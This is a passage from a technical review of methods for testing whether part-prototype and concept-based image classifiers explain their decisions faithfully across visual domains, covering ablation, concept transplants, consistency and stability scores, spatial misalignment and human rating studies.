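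Accuracy may also fall at similar steps in both domains regardless of which prototypes are removed. Suppose that each of ten prototypes contributes 1 point to the motorcycle score and the strongest rival class has 5.5 points. After four removals, the score is 6 and the prediction is still "motorcycle". The fifth removal lowers the score to 5 and changes the prediction, whichever five prototypes are masked. If most images in both domains have similar margins, accuracy will drop sharply at about the fifth removal in both, and the correlation will be high even if the order of the prototypes is arbitrary.

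A further problem is that both domains share the classifier's weights. In any image, masking a prototype lowers the score of its class by:

loss in score = weight of the prototype × its similarity to the best-matching patch

Suppose the weights of the wheel, frame and seat prototypes are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. In renderings, each prototype matches the correct part with a similarity of 2, so the losses are 3, 2 and 1 points. In photographs, each matches only a patch of background with a similarity of 0.7, so the losses are 1.05, 0.70 and 0.35 points. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, even though no prototype matches a part of the motorcycle in the photographs. How much this inflated the published correlations depends on how much the weights vary. They all start at 1 and change when the method refits the last layer.

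The test would also miss a wheel prototype that matches headlamps in photographs. If the prototype matches those headlamps as closely as it matches rendered wheels, masking it has the same effect in both domains.

Finally, the masking changes only the prototype classifier. The adapted network that the prototypes are meant to explain has its own classifier, so no removal changes its predictions. The result applies to the network only to the extent that both classifiers reach their decisions in the same way, and similar accuracy is weak evidence that they do.

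### Classes with almost nothing to lose

The low correlation for Sink has a simpler explanation than a failure to transfer knowledge. If the model classified only one clipart sink correctly, as its 2.38% accuracy suggests, only one removal could lower the target accuracy, and the others would produce a loss of zero. Accuracy on product pictures, by contrast, could fall by the full 100 points.

Because of the tied zeros, the coefficient can't exceed 0.52 with ten removals, ten different source losses and a single non-zero target loss. It reaches 0.52 only if the removal with the largest source loss is also the one that changes the result for the single clipart image. So Sink would seem to have transferred poorly even if every sink prototype had the same relative importance in both domains.

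Xiao and colleagues attribute Sink's low accuracy to its low correlation, but the low accuracy could have caused the low correlation. The mismatched patches they found are better evidence of a failure, because they don't depend on how many images the model classified correctly.

Computer is more informative. Its 21.88% accuracy matches seven correct answers out of 32, which leaves room for losses at several steps. A low correlation there is less likely to be just a floor effect, though seven images would still be a small sample.

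Xiao and colleagues chose the four classes from 780 combinations of a class and a task because their accuracies differed so much. This choice makes it impossible to separate the effect of transfer from the effect of the starting accuracy. The useful comparison would be between classes with the same target accuracy but different correlations. If such classes also differed in how well their patches matched, the correlation would measure something that accuracy doesn't.

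### Controls that would make the comparison stronger

Masking prototypes at random would show how much of the agreement would appear whichever prototypes were masked. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses this control in a study of language models. It removes attention heads, components that combine information from different words, in a chosen order, then subtracts the average accuracy after random removals to isolate the additional loss. For Flowers, a researcher could mask the ten prototypes in many random orders and subtract the average curve in each domain. If masking the first three prototypes lowered clipart accuracy by 40 points and masking three random ones lowered it by 35, only the 5-point difference would be evidence that the chosen three matter more.

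As another check, the researcher could replace the learned prototypes with randomly chosen patches from the same class, refit the last layer and repeat the test. If the losses in the two domains correlated just as well, the original correlation would not specifically support the learned prototypes.

Class scores would avoid the floor effect, because the score for "sink" can fall in every clipart image, not just those the model classifies correctly. Accuracy also hides changes in classes that the model recognises well. In *But that's not why* (2022), masking the prototypes that didn't overlap with the pictured bird (on average 206 of 2,000) lowered a bird classifier's accuracy only from 77.8% to 77%. Class scores would show whether those prototypes contributed very little or affected the scores without often changing which class scored highest.

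*A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) uses probabilities in a similar way. It removes concepts from images and compares the change in each concept's measured importance with the fall in the probability of the class. Across all the concepts and classifiers tested, Spearman's coefficient was 0.656, with a p-value below one in a million. This is lower than the 0.9 in the invented example, but it is much stronger evidence because it rests on more than five pairs of numbers.

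Using scores doesn't solve the problem of shared weights and may even make it more visible, since the weight multiplies every loss. The researcher should mask each prototype alone, then restore it, and divide the resulting loss by the prototype's weight. This gives the prototype's average similarity in each domain. The researcher could then subtract the prototype's similarity on images without the part. In the example above, a wheel prototype with a similarity of 0.7 on both photographed motorcycles and photographed boats would have an adjusted effect of zero in the target domain.

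Ablation in the base model would address the objection that the network being explained never changes. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) removes concepts by setting some of the network's own weights to zero. To remove the leading concept for the class "lionfish", for example, it zeroes 204 of 2,048 weights. It then plots how much accuracy falls on training images and on validation images as it removes more concepts. The same procedure would work with source and target images in place of training and validation images.

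Xiao and colleagues' prototypes are single points in feature space, so no weight in the adapted network corresponds to any one of them. A researcher could instead take the cell that best matches the wheel prototype, replace its vector with the average vector for that domain, and run the network's own classifier on the altered grid. As a control, the researcher could change a different cell's vector by the same amount.

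The results should be broken down by class. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single units from convolutional networks. Removing any one unit did not hurt overall accuracy, but it significantly reduced accuracy on particular classes. An average over all 65 Office-Home classes could therefore show almost no loss in either domain, even if a unit matters for recognizing sinks in product pictures but not in clipart.

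### Moving concepts from one image to another

A newer kind of test adds concepts as well as removing them, by changing the features of the model being explained. It builds on *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025), which finds two directions for each concept. A feature vector moves along the encoding direction s when the concept becomes stronger, and the decoding direction w is used to measure how strong the concept is.

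The direction w used to measure a concept differs from the concept's own direction s because a feature vector also contains unrelated material. In the simplest case, the vector is x = αs + βd, where α is the strength of the concept and d is a distracting direction. Measuring along w recovers α only if w is perpendicular to d and w · s = 1. For example, if s = (1, 0) and d = (1, 1), then w = (1, −1). If α is 3 and β is 2, the vector is x = (5, 2). Measuring along w gives 5 − 2 = 3, the correct strength, while measuring along s gives 5, which includes 2 from the distracting direction.

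Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) used this method in *Why Fake?* to explain a deepfake detector, a network that labels faces as real or fake. The detector was trained on FaceForensics++, which contains real faces and four types of manipulated ones. They extracted 16 concepts from one of the detector's later layers and gave them names such as "fake-mouth" and "real-nose".

Their main test of faithfulness transplants concepts from a donor image to a recipient. They split the features of each image into two components:

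features = base + Σ (coefficient of each concept × its encoding direction)

The base is a version of the features in which every concept sits at the threshold of its own detector, neither clearly present nor clearly absent. Vanian and colleagues combine the recipient's base with the donor's coefficients and run the remaining layers of the detector being explained on the result. If the concepts drive the decision, that detector should give the label it gave the donor. They call the recipient the "source" and the donor the "target", but these are two images from the same dataset, not two domains.

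After the transplant, the detector's label matched the donor's in 87.34% of cases. This figure should be compared with a baseline, because there are only two labels and about 78% of the test images are fake. If the pairs were drawn at random from the test images and the detector's labels had about the same split, a transplant that did nothing would still match the donor's label in 0.78² + 0.22², or about 66%, of pairs. A transplant that made every image look fake to the detector would match in about 78%.

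Under the same assumptions, about 34% of the pairs have different labels, and only these test the method. The transplant failed in 12.66% of all pairs. Even if every failure fell among the pairs with different labels, it would have succeeded in about 63% of them. This is real evidence that the coefficients influence the decision, but the overall success rate of 87.34% makes it look stronger than it is. Reporting the result for pairs with different labels would have shown how often the transplant works when it is actually tested. Vanian and colleagues also tried between 12 and 24 concepts and chose 16 partly by the transplant's success rate, so the reported rate may be somewhat optimistic.

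In a separate test, they took images that the detector had misclassified and strengthened or weakened chosen concepts to push the prediction towards the correct label. This corrected 99.8% of the errors. However, the correct label determined the direction of each push, and with two classes any sufficiently strong push in that direction will succeed. The result shows that the concepts can steer the detector. Testing whether they steer it better than other directions would require a comparison with random directions of equal strength, as Doumanoglou and colleagues do when they measure how sensitive a network is to a concept.

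A concept can steer a prediction without explaining it. Moving the features along the direction of one of the 16 concepts raised the "real" prediction very consistently, with a sensitivity score of 0.98 on a scale from −1 to 1. But that concept was active in 0.0% of the images, real or fake, so it can't explain any decision in the dataset, even though the detector would respond to it if it appeared. Similarly, a wheel concept might be able to raise the motorcycle score in both domains but be present only in renderings.

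### A transplant between domains

The operation used in the deepfake experiment could also compare domains, although that experiment involves no domain adaptation. A researcher could combine the concept coefficients of a rendered bus with the base of a photographed motorcycle and check whether an adapted network now predicts "bus". The image supplying the coefficients and the image supplying the base can each be a rendering or a photograph, which gives four useful combinations.

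Suppose that transplants from photograph to photograph succeed 85% of the time and transplants from rendering to photograph only 50%. Transplanted coefficients would then influence how the network classifies photographs, but those taken from renderings would not have the same effect as those taken from photographs. If the two rates were equal, the network would be treating the coefficients as interchangeable. Transplanting tests this more directly than comparing accuracy curves does, because it puts coefficients from one domain into an image from the other. Using the twelve classes of VisDA or the 65 of Office-Home would also make chance agreement much rarer than with two labels.

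Transplanting concepts between images of the same class but different domains would be a good control. Putting the concepts of a rendered motorcycle into a photographed one should leave the prediction unchanged. If the network often stopped predicting "motorcycle", mixing the domains would itself be harming its performance, probably because a photographic base with rendered concepts is off-distribution.

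To test a single part, the researcher would transplant only the wheel's coefficient and measure the change in the motorcycle score. This would still miss a concept that responds to wheels in renderings and headlamps in photographs. The transplant takes place after the concept has been measured, so it shows that the coefficient has the same effect in both domains, whichever part of the image produced it.

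Vanian and colleagues warn that their directions probably don't transfer to other models or datasets. Directions learned from renderings alone might split photographs badly into base and concepts, and a transplant would then fail because of the split, not the network. Learning the directions from both domains together should reduce this problem and requires no labels.

An average over different kinds of image can hide large differences between them, as the deepfake data suggest. On test images, the "fake-mouth" concept was active in 81.7% of faces made with the DeepFakes technique but in only 14.9% of those made with NeuralTextures, close to the 13.0% for real faces. An overall success rate of 87.34% could therefore combine very good results for one technique with poor results for another.

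### How far concept sets overlap

Sinha and colleagues take a different approach and compare which concepts are present in two images of the same class. For images xᵢ and xⱼ with concept sets Cᵢ and Cⱼ, they calculate:

overlap = |Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ| / |Cᵢ ∪ Cⱼ|

The concept overlap between two images is the number of concepts they share divided by the number found in either. If one motorcycle has the concepts wheel, frame and seat and another has wheel, frame and headlamp, they share two of four concepts, so the overlap is 0.5. Sinha and colleagues call this "concept fidelity", though it doesn't compare the explanation with the model's behaviour. Their model gives every concept a continuous value, and they don't state how large the value must be for the concept to count as present.

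The paper reports averages for each domain when it serves as the target. Both results tables appear to swap the labels of two datasets. The columns under "DomainNet" are A, C, P and R, which fit Office-Home's art, clipart, product and real-world images. The columns under "OfficeHome" are C, P, R and S, which fit the clipart, painting, real and sketch images that the paper uses from DomainNet. The paper's descriptions of the datasets confirm the swap, since only Office-Home has an art domain and only DomainNet has sketches. The table below uses the corrected labels. SENN is an earlier self-explaining network, and BotCL is a concept-learning method that also rewards similarity within a class.

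| Target domain | SENN | BotCL | Without grounding or contrastive training | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA, renderings | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| VisDA, photographs | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Office-Home, art | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Office-Home, clipart | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Office-Home, product pictures | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Office-Home, everyday photographs | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
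| DomainNet, clipart | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| DomainNet, paintings | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| DomainNet, photographs | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| DomainNet, sketches | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

The full method scores far above SENN in every domain, but about the same as BotCL. It scores higher than BotCL in five of these ten domains, ties in two and scores lower in three, and the difference is never more than 0.02. Sinha and colleagues also tested three collections of digits, where the full method scored between 0.89 and 0.94, within 0.01 of BotCL.

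Overlap can be high even when the concepts are meaningless. If every concept were active in a random 90% of images, two images would have an expected overlap of 0.9 / (2 − 0.9), or about 0.82, which is roughly the result for VisDA. An image of a motorcycle and an image of a bus would then overlap as much as two images of motorcycles. Also reporting the overlap between images of different classes would make the score more informative. That comparison still wouldn't show whether the concepts represent parts, because a model with a single concept for each class, identical to the class label, would score 1 within classes and 0 between them.

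Training can also make concept values similar. Sinha and colleagues varied the strength of grounding, the loss that pulls an image's concept values towards a reference for its class. For the shift from art to clipart, the average distance to the reference was 1.8 without grounding, with an accuracy of 53.3%. The distance fell to 0.32 at the usual strength, with an accuracy of 58.7%, and to 0.01 at ten times that strength, with an accuracy of 54.0%. The strongest setting therefore made the concept values nearly identical but removed nearly all the gain in accuracy.

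The score also does not measure whether the model uses the concepts. A wheel concept present in every motorcycle counts fully, even if the later layers do not use it. The formula requires only that the two images belong to the same class, so a set of photographs can score well without being compared with renderings.

A version suited to domain adaptation would pair each photograph with a rendering and compare how much each concept contributes instead of whether it is present. Removing each concept in turn would measure its contribution. The overlap would be the sum of the smaller of each concept's two contributions, divided by the sum of the larger. If the wheel, frame and seat contribute 3, 2 and 1 points in the rendering and 3, 0.5 and 0 in the photograph, the overlap is 3.5 / 6, or about 0.58. Counting only presence would give 1 if all three parts were detected in both images, even though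 the seat contributes nothing in the photograph.

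## Measuring whether matched regions show the same part

To detect a prototype that matches motorcycle wheels in renderings but headlamps in photographs, a researcher has to know which part each box contains. CUB has part labels, but only for birds, so most of the measurements below come from bird photographs.

### Consistency and stability

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, turned the part labels into two scores. To find out which part a prototype matches in an image, they:

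1. enlarge the prototype's similarity map to the size of the image and find its highest point;
2. centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on that point;
3. record which annotated parts lie inside the box.

They repeat this for every test image of the prototype's class and calculate how often each part i falls inside the box:

aᵢ = (test images with part i in the box) / (all test images of the class)

A prototype is consistent if its largest aᵢ is at least 0.8. Suppose a sparrow class has 30 test images, and the box contains the beak in 26 of them, the throat in 17 and a wing in 2. The beak's frequency is 0.87, so the prototype is consistent. The score for a network with M prototypes is the share that pass:

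consistency = (number of prototypes with max aᵢ ≥ 0.8) / M

To measure stability, Huang and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each image and locate the box again. A prototype's stability is the share of images in which the box contains exactly the same parts as before. The network's score is the average stability of all its prototypes.

Across five underlying networks, only 15.1% to 31.6% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent, and its stability was between 53.8% and 60.4%. Most of the prototypes therefore didn't match the same part from image to image, even within a single domain. Huang and colleagues conclude that a few selected pictures are unreliable evidence about prototypes. This also applies to the example images published for TCPL.

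With a ResNet-34 network, training ProtoPNet with a different similarity function, a penalty that makes the prototypes of a class differ from one another, and new settings raised its consistency from 15.1% to 52.9%. Letting each prototype contribute only to its own class raised consistency to 67.5%. Adding a loss that makes the later layers preserve more of the image's spatial layout raised it to 70.6%.

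Restricting prototypes to their own class helps because ordinary training imposes conflicting objectives. A wing prototype for the chipping sparrow must match that bird's wing but not the almost identical wing of the field sparrow. The separation term that Xiao and colleagues use could create the same conflict for motorcycle and bicycle wheels.

Both scores have limitations. The box covers about a tenth of a 224-pixel image, and a bird's beak, forehead, eyes and throat are close together, so one box often contains several of them. A prototype that scores as consistent may be responding to any of these parts. As printed, the formula also divides by all test images of the class, so a prototype for the left leg scores lower when that leg isn't visible in some images. Dividing by only the images in which the part is visible would be fairer.

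The 0.8 cut-off makes verdicts on individual prototypes unreliable. With 30 test images, a prototype whose box would contain the beak in 75% of all such photographs still passes about one time in three.

Stability doesn't require a prototype to match any part. If the box always contains only sky, the list of parts is empty both before and after the noise, and the prototype counts as perfectly stable. A high stability score is therefore only useful alongside a high consistency score.

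### Recent scores on birds

Huang and colleagues found that more accurate networks generally had higher consistency and stability. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) report an exception in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*. They built ProtoPNet on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and used five prototypes for each of the 200 bird species. It classified 88.16% of the photographs correctly, but only 1.30% of the prototypes were consistent. In the examples they show, the strongest responses are mostly outside the bird.

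Their own method discards background patches, then clusters the remaining patch vectors of each class and uses each cluster's average as a prototype. It reached a consistency of 66.40% and a stability of 82.97%. When they kept the background patches, consistency fell to 28.40% but stability barely changed, at 82.33%, as one would expect if prototypes that match the background also score high on stability.

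A network could also score well on consistency if all its prototypes matched the head. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure distinctiveness, which is 1 minus the average overlap between the boxes of a class's prototypes in the same image. Their method scored 94.45%. Huang and colleagues' model was slightly more consistent on the same DINOv2 network but scored 72.12% on distinctiveness. ProtoPNet scored 11.99%, so its five boxes mostly covered the same region.

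*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, August 2026) reported a consistency of 50.5% and a stability of 75.9%. OPAL reserves five output channels for each class, and all the channels compete for every cell of the grid. Each channel then takes its evidence from the single cell where it is strongest.

| Model | Underlying network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-152 | 28.3% | 56.7% | 78.0% |
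| Huang and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 70.8% | 85.1% |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50.5% | 75.9% | 85.6% |
| ProtoPNet | DINOv2 | 1.3% | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Huang and colleagues | DINOv2 | 67.8% | 74.4% | 90.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | DINOv2 | 66.4% | 83.0% | 90.8% |

Carretero and colleagues rank OPAL second on both scores among seven methods. The ranking is hard to interpret because several of the older scores come from a different underlying network, and the comparison omits the model by Huang and colleagues, which was more consistent. LucidPPN had the highest consistency, at 71.2%, but it benefited from part masks that another model produced.

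A comparison within OPAL is more informative. Removing the competition between channels and the rule that picks the strongest cell lowered accuracy only from 85.6% to 85.0%, but it lowered consistency from 50.5% to 40.3% and stability from 75.9% to 65.1%.

### Evidence from outside the box

Two patches can be close in feature space without looking alike to a person. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, credit this finding to *This looks like that... does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021), which also showed that ProtoPNet's matches are not robust to changes such as JPEG compression. Huang and colleagues cite the same paper for the observation that a slight change to an image can make a prototype match a completely different part. Compression matters for domain adaptation because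 two collections of photographs can be compressed differently without any visible difference.

The explanation can also be wrong about where the evidence came from, because a cell's vector can depend on pixels far outside the box. Sacha and colleagues call this spatial misalignment. They define it as the largest possible change in a prototype's similarity map when only pixels outside the highlighted region are altered. A perfectly aligned explanation has a change of zero.

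Their benchmark searches for such changes in every CUB test image. It takes the prototype with the highest similarity and draws the smallest rectangle around the top 10% of values in its enlarged map. It then alters the pixels outside the rectangle in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower the similarity. No pixel may change by more than 0.01 in one step or 0.4 in total. The benchmark reports:

- how far the box moves, as 1 minus the overlap between the old and new boxes;
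- the percentage by which the prototype's highest similarity falls;
- how many more prototypes from other classes now have a higher similarity than this one;
- how much accuracy falls.

| Model (ResNet-34) | Box movement | Fall in similarity | Prototypes overtaking | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5%, 70.4% |
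| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| ProtoPNet with compensation | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5%, 74.0% |

In the motorcycle example, a fall of 23.7% would lower the wheel's similarity from 3 to about 2.3, even though the wheel itself hadn't changed. TesNet's similarity fell much less. Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet's similarity function is the reason, since removing its special training losses made little difference. TesNet's accuracy still fell by 5.8 points, so changes outside the box can affect the decision even when they have little effect on the chosen prototype's similarity.

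To compensate for misalignment, Sacha and colleagues pass each training image through the network twice. The second time, they hide everything outside the region that one prototype highlights and penalise any difference between the two similarity maps. They also cover random rectangles in half the training images with grey or noise. The last row of the table shows the results with both changes. Covering rectangles without the second pass reduced the fall in similarity from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised the original accuracy to 78.6%. The second pass makes training about 40% slower.

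The benchmark uses the most damaging change it can find. Its results therefore show how much the rest of the image can affect a match, which may be more than it usually does. The search can also miss worse changes, so a low figure doesn't guarantee that the possible effect is small. Compensation can't help explain finished classifiers, such as the frozen networks of Xiao and colleagues, because it retrains the network.

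Misalignment could be especially misleading across domains, because backgrounds also change. A wheel prototype might depend partly on the road beneath the wheel. In a rendering without a road, the box could still sit on the wheel while the similarity falls, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network fails to recognise rendered wheels. Researchers could test this with ordinary images by using VisDA's 3D models to render the same motorcycle against several backgrounds and measuring how much the wheel's similarity to the prototype varies.

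### The same part in two domains

The consistency score needs only a small change to cover two domains. A researcher would calculate the frequency of each part separately for the source and the target, instead of pooling all test images, and then compare the most frequent part in each.

An invented example uses a motorcycle prototype, 50 photographs and 50 sketches. A box can contain both a wheel and a seat, so the percentages for the parts needn't add up to 100.

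| What the box contains | Photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 90% | 18% |
| Seat | 12% | 6% |
| No annotated part | 6% | 78% |

The prototype consistently matches the wheel in photographs but lands on the background in most sketches. The wheel is still the most frequent *annotated* part in the sketches, at 18%, so ignoring the background would make the prototype appear to match the same part in both domains. To avoid this error, the researcher has to count "no part" as a category or require the matched part to reach a minimum frequency in each domain.

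Pooling the images can also hide the failure. With 450 photographs, 50 sketches and the same percentages, the box would contain the wheel in 405 + 9 = 414 of 500 images, or 82.8%, which is enough to pass the original test.

A stricter score would require one part to reach the threshold in both domains:

two-domain consistency = share of prototypes for which some part i has aᵢ(source) ≥ 0.8 and aᵢ(target) ≥ 0.8

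The prototype in the table fails under this version. So does one that matches the wheel in 90% of photographs and the headlamp in 85% of sketches, even though it is consistent within each domain. Also reporting the ordinary consistency score for each domain would distinguish these cases. Low consistency in sketches would suggest that the prototype has no stable meaning there, while high consistency in both domains with a low joint score would suggest that it has a different meaning in each.

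Scaling the box to the object would make the domains comparable. A motorcycle may fill a product picture but occupy a small area of a street photograph, so a fixed box of 72 pixels would contain more of its parts in the street photograph. Placing boxes at random on the object would give a baseline for each domain, since a box could land on a large part, such as a wheel, by chance. The test should also exclude sketches that omit the part. Examining these separately would show which region the prototype is matched to when the part is missing.

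The obstacle is the lack of part labels. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2024) write in *TIDE* that existing datasets for domain generalisation, the task of making a classifier work on domains it has never seen, have no such fine-grained annotations. They had to annotate Office-Home, DomainNet and other datasets automatically. A first test could use just 720 labelled images, with parts marked in 30 renderings and 30 photographs for each of VisDA's twelve classes.

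### Letting another model supply the labels

Even where part labels exist, they can be incomplete. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that the annotations they examined missed concepts their classifier FaCT uses, such as a ship's mast or the blaze on a dog's face. They therefore propose C², a consistency score that uses DINOv2 to compare regions.

For each concept and image I, they average DINOv2's feature vectors over all the pixels, weighting each pixel by its contribution to the concept. The resulting vector, e_I, describes what the concept responded to. They then compare all pairs of different images:

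consistency = Σ S_I × S_J × cos(e_I, e_J)

S_I is the concept's strength in image I, scaled so that the strengths add up to 1. C² is the average of this consistency over all concepts, minus the consistency of a "random concept", which highlights a random region of every image.

FaCT's concepts scored 0.37 on C², compared with 0.09 for the channels of the same kind of network without the added concept layer. In a user study, each of the 38 participants tended to rate concepts with a higher C² as more interpretable.

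The random baseline depends heavily on the range of images used. A random concept had a consistency of 0.0005 over all of ImageNet, but the average within a single class was about 0.40, because DINOv2 gives similar vectors to different parts of similar objects. A raw consistency of 0.4 for a wheel concept measured only on motorcycles would therefore be no better than chance.

To adapt C² to two domains, a researcher could compare only pairs of one source and one target image, and subtract a random concept's score on the same pairs. The researcher should also select images from each domain separately. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues evaluate each concept on the 5% of images that activate it most strongly, and if renderings activate a wheel concept more strongly than photographs do, that 5% might contain no photographs.

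DINOv2 is also poorly suited to evaluating models built on DINOv2. Zhu and colleagues' prototypes are averages of its patch vectors, so C² would partly measure DINOv2's consistency with itself.

In a CVPR 2025 paper, Agarwal and colleagues create part labels directly. They ask the language model GPT-3.5 for distinctive parts of each class that don't depend on the image's style, such as a cat's whiskers, eyes and ears. They then use the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw one example of the class with these parts. The generator's attention maps show which pixels correspond to a word such as "ears". A matching method called DIFT transfers this map to a real image. It compares the generator's internal features for the two images and finds the pixels with the highest cosine similarity.

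One synthetic image per class is enough to label images in all four domains of Office-Home, in a subset of DomainNet, and in two smaller collections, VLCS and PACS. VLCS has 10,729 images from four sources that differ mainly in background and viewpoint, while PACS has domains that include photographs and sketches. These maps could supply the part frequencies for a two-domain consistency score.

But Agarwal and colleagues only show examples of the transferred maps and don't measure how often the maps are right. A single synthetic motorcycle seen from the side may be a poor guide to one photographed from the front. The method also looks for the best match, so it can have trouble with missing parts, as the search by Xiao and colleagues does.

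Agarwal and colleagues use the maps to train a classifier on one domain and test it on others. On PACS, average accuracy was 49.35% with ordinary training and 49.93% when they also trained the network to label the parts and focus on the right regions. It rose to 73.67% when they added a loss that makes a part's features similar across altered copies of an image and different from those of other parts. Training the network to locate the parts made almost no difference to accuracy by itself, so a gain in accuracy would be poor evidence that a network has learned to locate them.

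Their classifier also checks its explanations. It stores an average feature vector for each part and flags a prediction if the parts of the predicted class don't resemble these averages closely enough. Unlike a search that always returns a best match, this check can report that a part is missing. In a photograph-to-sketch test, 72.2% of the predictions passed, and 93.8% of those were correct.

Some errors still pass the check. The supplement to *TIDE* shows a sketch of an elephant that the classifier labelled as a guitar. The classifier identified the lines on the trunk as strings and the dot-like eyes as tuning knobs, and both identifications passed the check. This is a real case of the kind of confusion in the wheel and headlamp example. The check relies on the classifier's own features, so it can't correct a confusion in those features.

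Visual prompt tuning adapts a frozen transformer by adding a few learned vectors to its input. In *Exploring Interpretability for Visual Prompt Tuning with Cross-Layer Concepts*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tie these vectors to concepts that all classes share, and assign each image patch to the concept with the highest attention score there. A concept can in principle be absent from an image, because a wheel concept that does not score highest on any patch has no region to display. Sharing concepts would also help a two-domain test, because motorcycles, cars and buses could all provide evidence about the same wheel concept. However, their training rewards parts that stay consistent when the image is transformed, so consistency under similar transformations would be weak evidence of a shared meaning.

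A model that supplies labels also makes mistakes, and it may make more of them in one domain than in the other. Suppose a matching model recognises a wheel inside the box 95% of the time in photographs but only 70% of the time in sketches. A prototype that always finds the wheel would then score 95% and 70%, and would fall below the 0.8 threshold in sketches because of the matching model's errors.

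A researcher can correct for this by labelling a sample of boxes by hand in each domain. Let s be the share of boxes with a wheel that the matching model labels correctly, and f the share of boxes without a wheel in which it wrongly reports one. If the model reports a wheel in a share m of all boxes, the true share is:

true share = (m − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.70, f = 0.05 and m = 0.63, the true share is 0.58 / 0.65, or about 89%, so the prototype would pass after all.

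The correction assumes that the matching model's mistakes are unrelated to the prototype's. If both mistake headlamps for wheels in sketches, the matching model will count the prototype's wrong boxes as matches, and the corrected figure will be too high. The hand-labelled sample should therefore include enough of the boxes that the prototype selects, since boxes placed at random would rarely contain a headlamp.

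## Asking people whether the parts correspond

A matching model that confuses headlamps with wheels can't be used to detect the same confusion in a prototype, but a person looking at the two patches can usually see it. Researchers have asked people to judge whether matched patches show the same part, to name concepts, and to use explanations to predict the classifier's output or notice its errors. People can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. For example, someone could agree that both patches contain a wheel, call the concept "wheel", and still not expect the classifier to label a photographed scooter as a bus.

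### Judging whether two patches match

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) tested six part-prototype classifiers and ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and clusters them into concepts. The images showed birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had to pass a qualification test and answer check questions hidden among the real ones.

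In the matching task, workers saw two pairs of images side by side, each showing a prototype and the region it had matched in a new image. They picked the pair whose marked regions were conceptually closer, or chose "both" or "none". In another task, they saw only a prototype and judged whether it marked an identifying part of the animal or car. In a third, they guessed which class the classifier had chosen.

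| Method | Prototypes accepted | Matches judged similar | Outputs guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

Workers accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but fewer than half of its matches. So a clear picture of a wheel in the explanation doesn't guarantee that the classifier found a wheel in the new image. These matches were all within one domain, so a similar acceptance rate for pairs of renderings and photographs wouldn't show that the change of domain caused the mismatches.

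Davoodi and colleagues suggest that the matches are poor because a classifier only needs an image to be closer to the right class's prototype than to those of other classes, even if the two patches don't look alike. Matching a motorcycle's headlamp to a wheel prototype could work as well as matching its wheel, if nothing on a bus came closer to the prototype. With a single prototype per class, TesNet still classified about 88% of the cats, dogs and related animals correctly, although its prototypes looked very different from the regions they matched.

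The study doesn't report how often workers would accept two patches paired at random, so the 43% has no clear baseline. Workers' answers may also have depended on the other pair on the screen. They accepted 31% of TesNet's matches when the other pair came from SPARROW and 53% when it came from ProtoTree, though some of that difference is probably chance.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared people's similarity ratings with the model's scores. For ProtoTree the correlation was 0.06, so the two were practically unrelated. For ProtoPNet the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in two tasks, and Kim and colleagues infer a gap between people's judgments and the model's because neither is significantly negative. They evidently count a negative coefficient as agreement, presumably because rank 1 is the model's closest match. The p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are what ten data points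 would give. With so few points, even a moderate correlation like −0.52 can't reach significance, so the result doesn't establish that people and ProtoPNet disagree.

Davoodi and colleagues also object to the fine-grained rating scale in *HIVE*, since people may interpret its points differently. They criticise the rectangles because a rectangle can include parts of the bird when the model responded only to the background. Instead, they outlined the areas with activation above 70%. Elhadri and colleagues, who surveyed work up to 2025, still describe the difference between human and model similarity as unresolved.

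### Naming a concept

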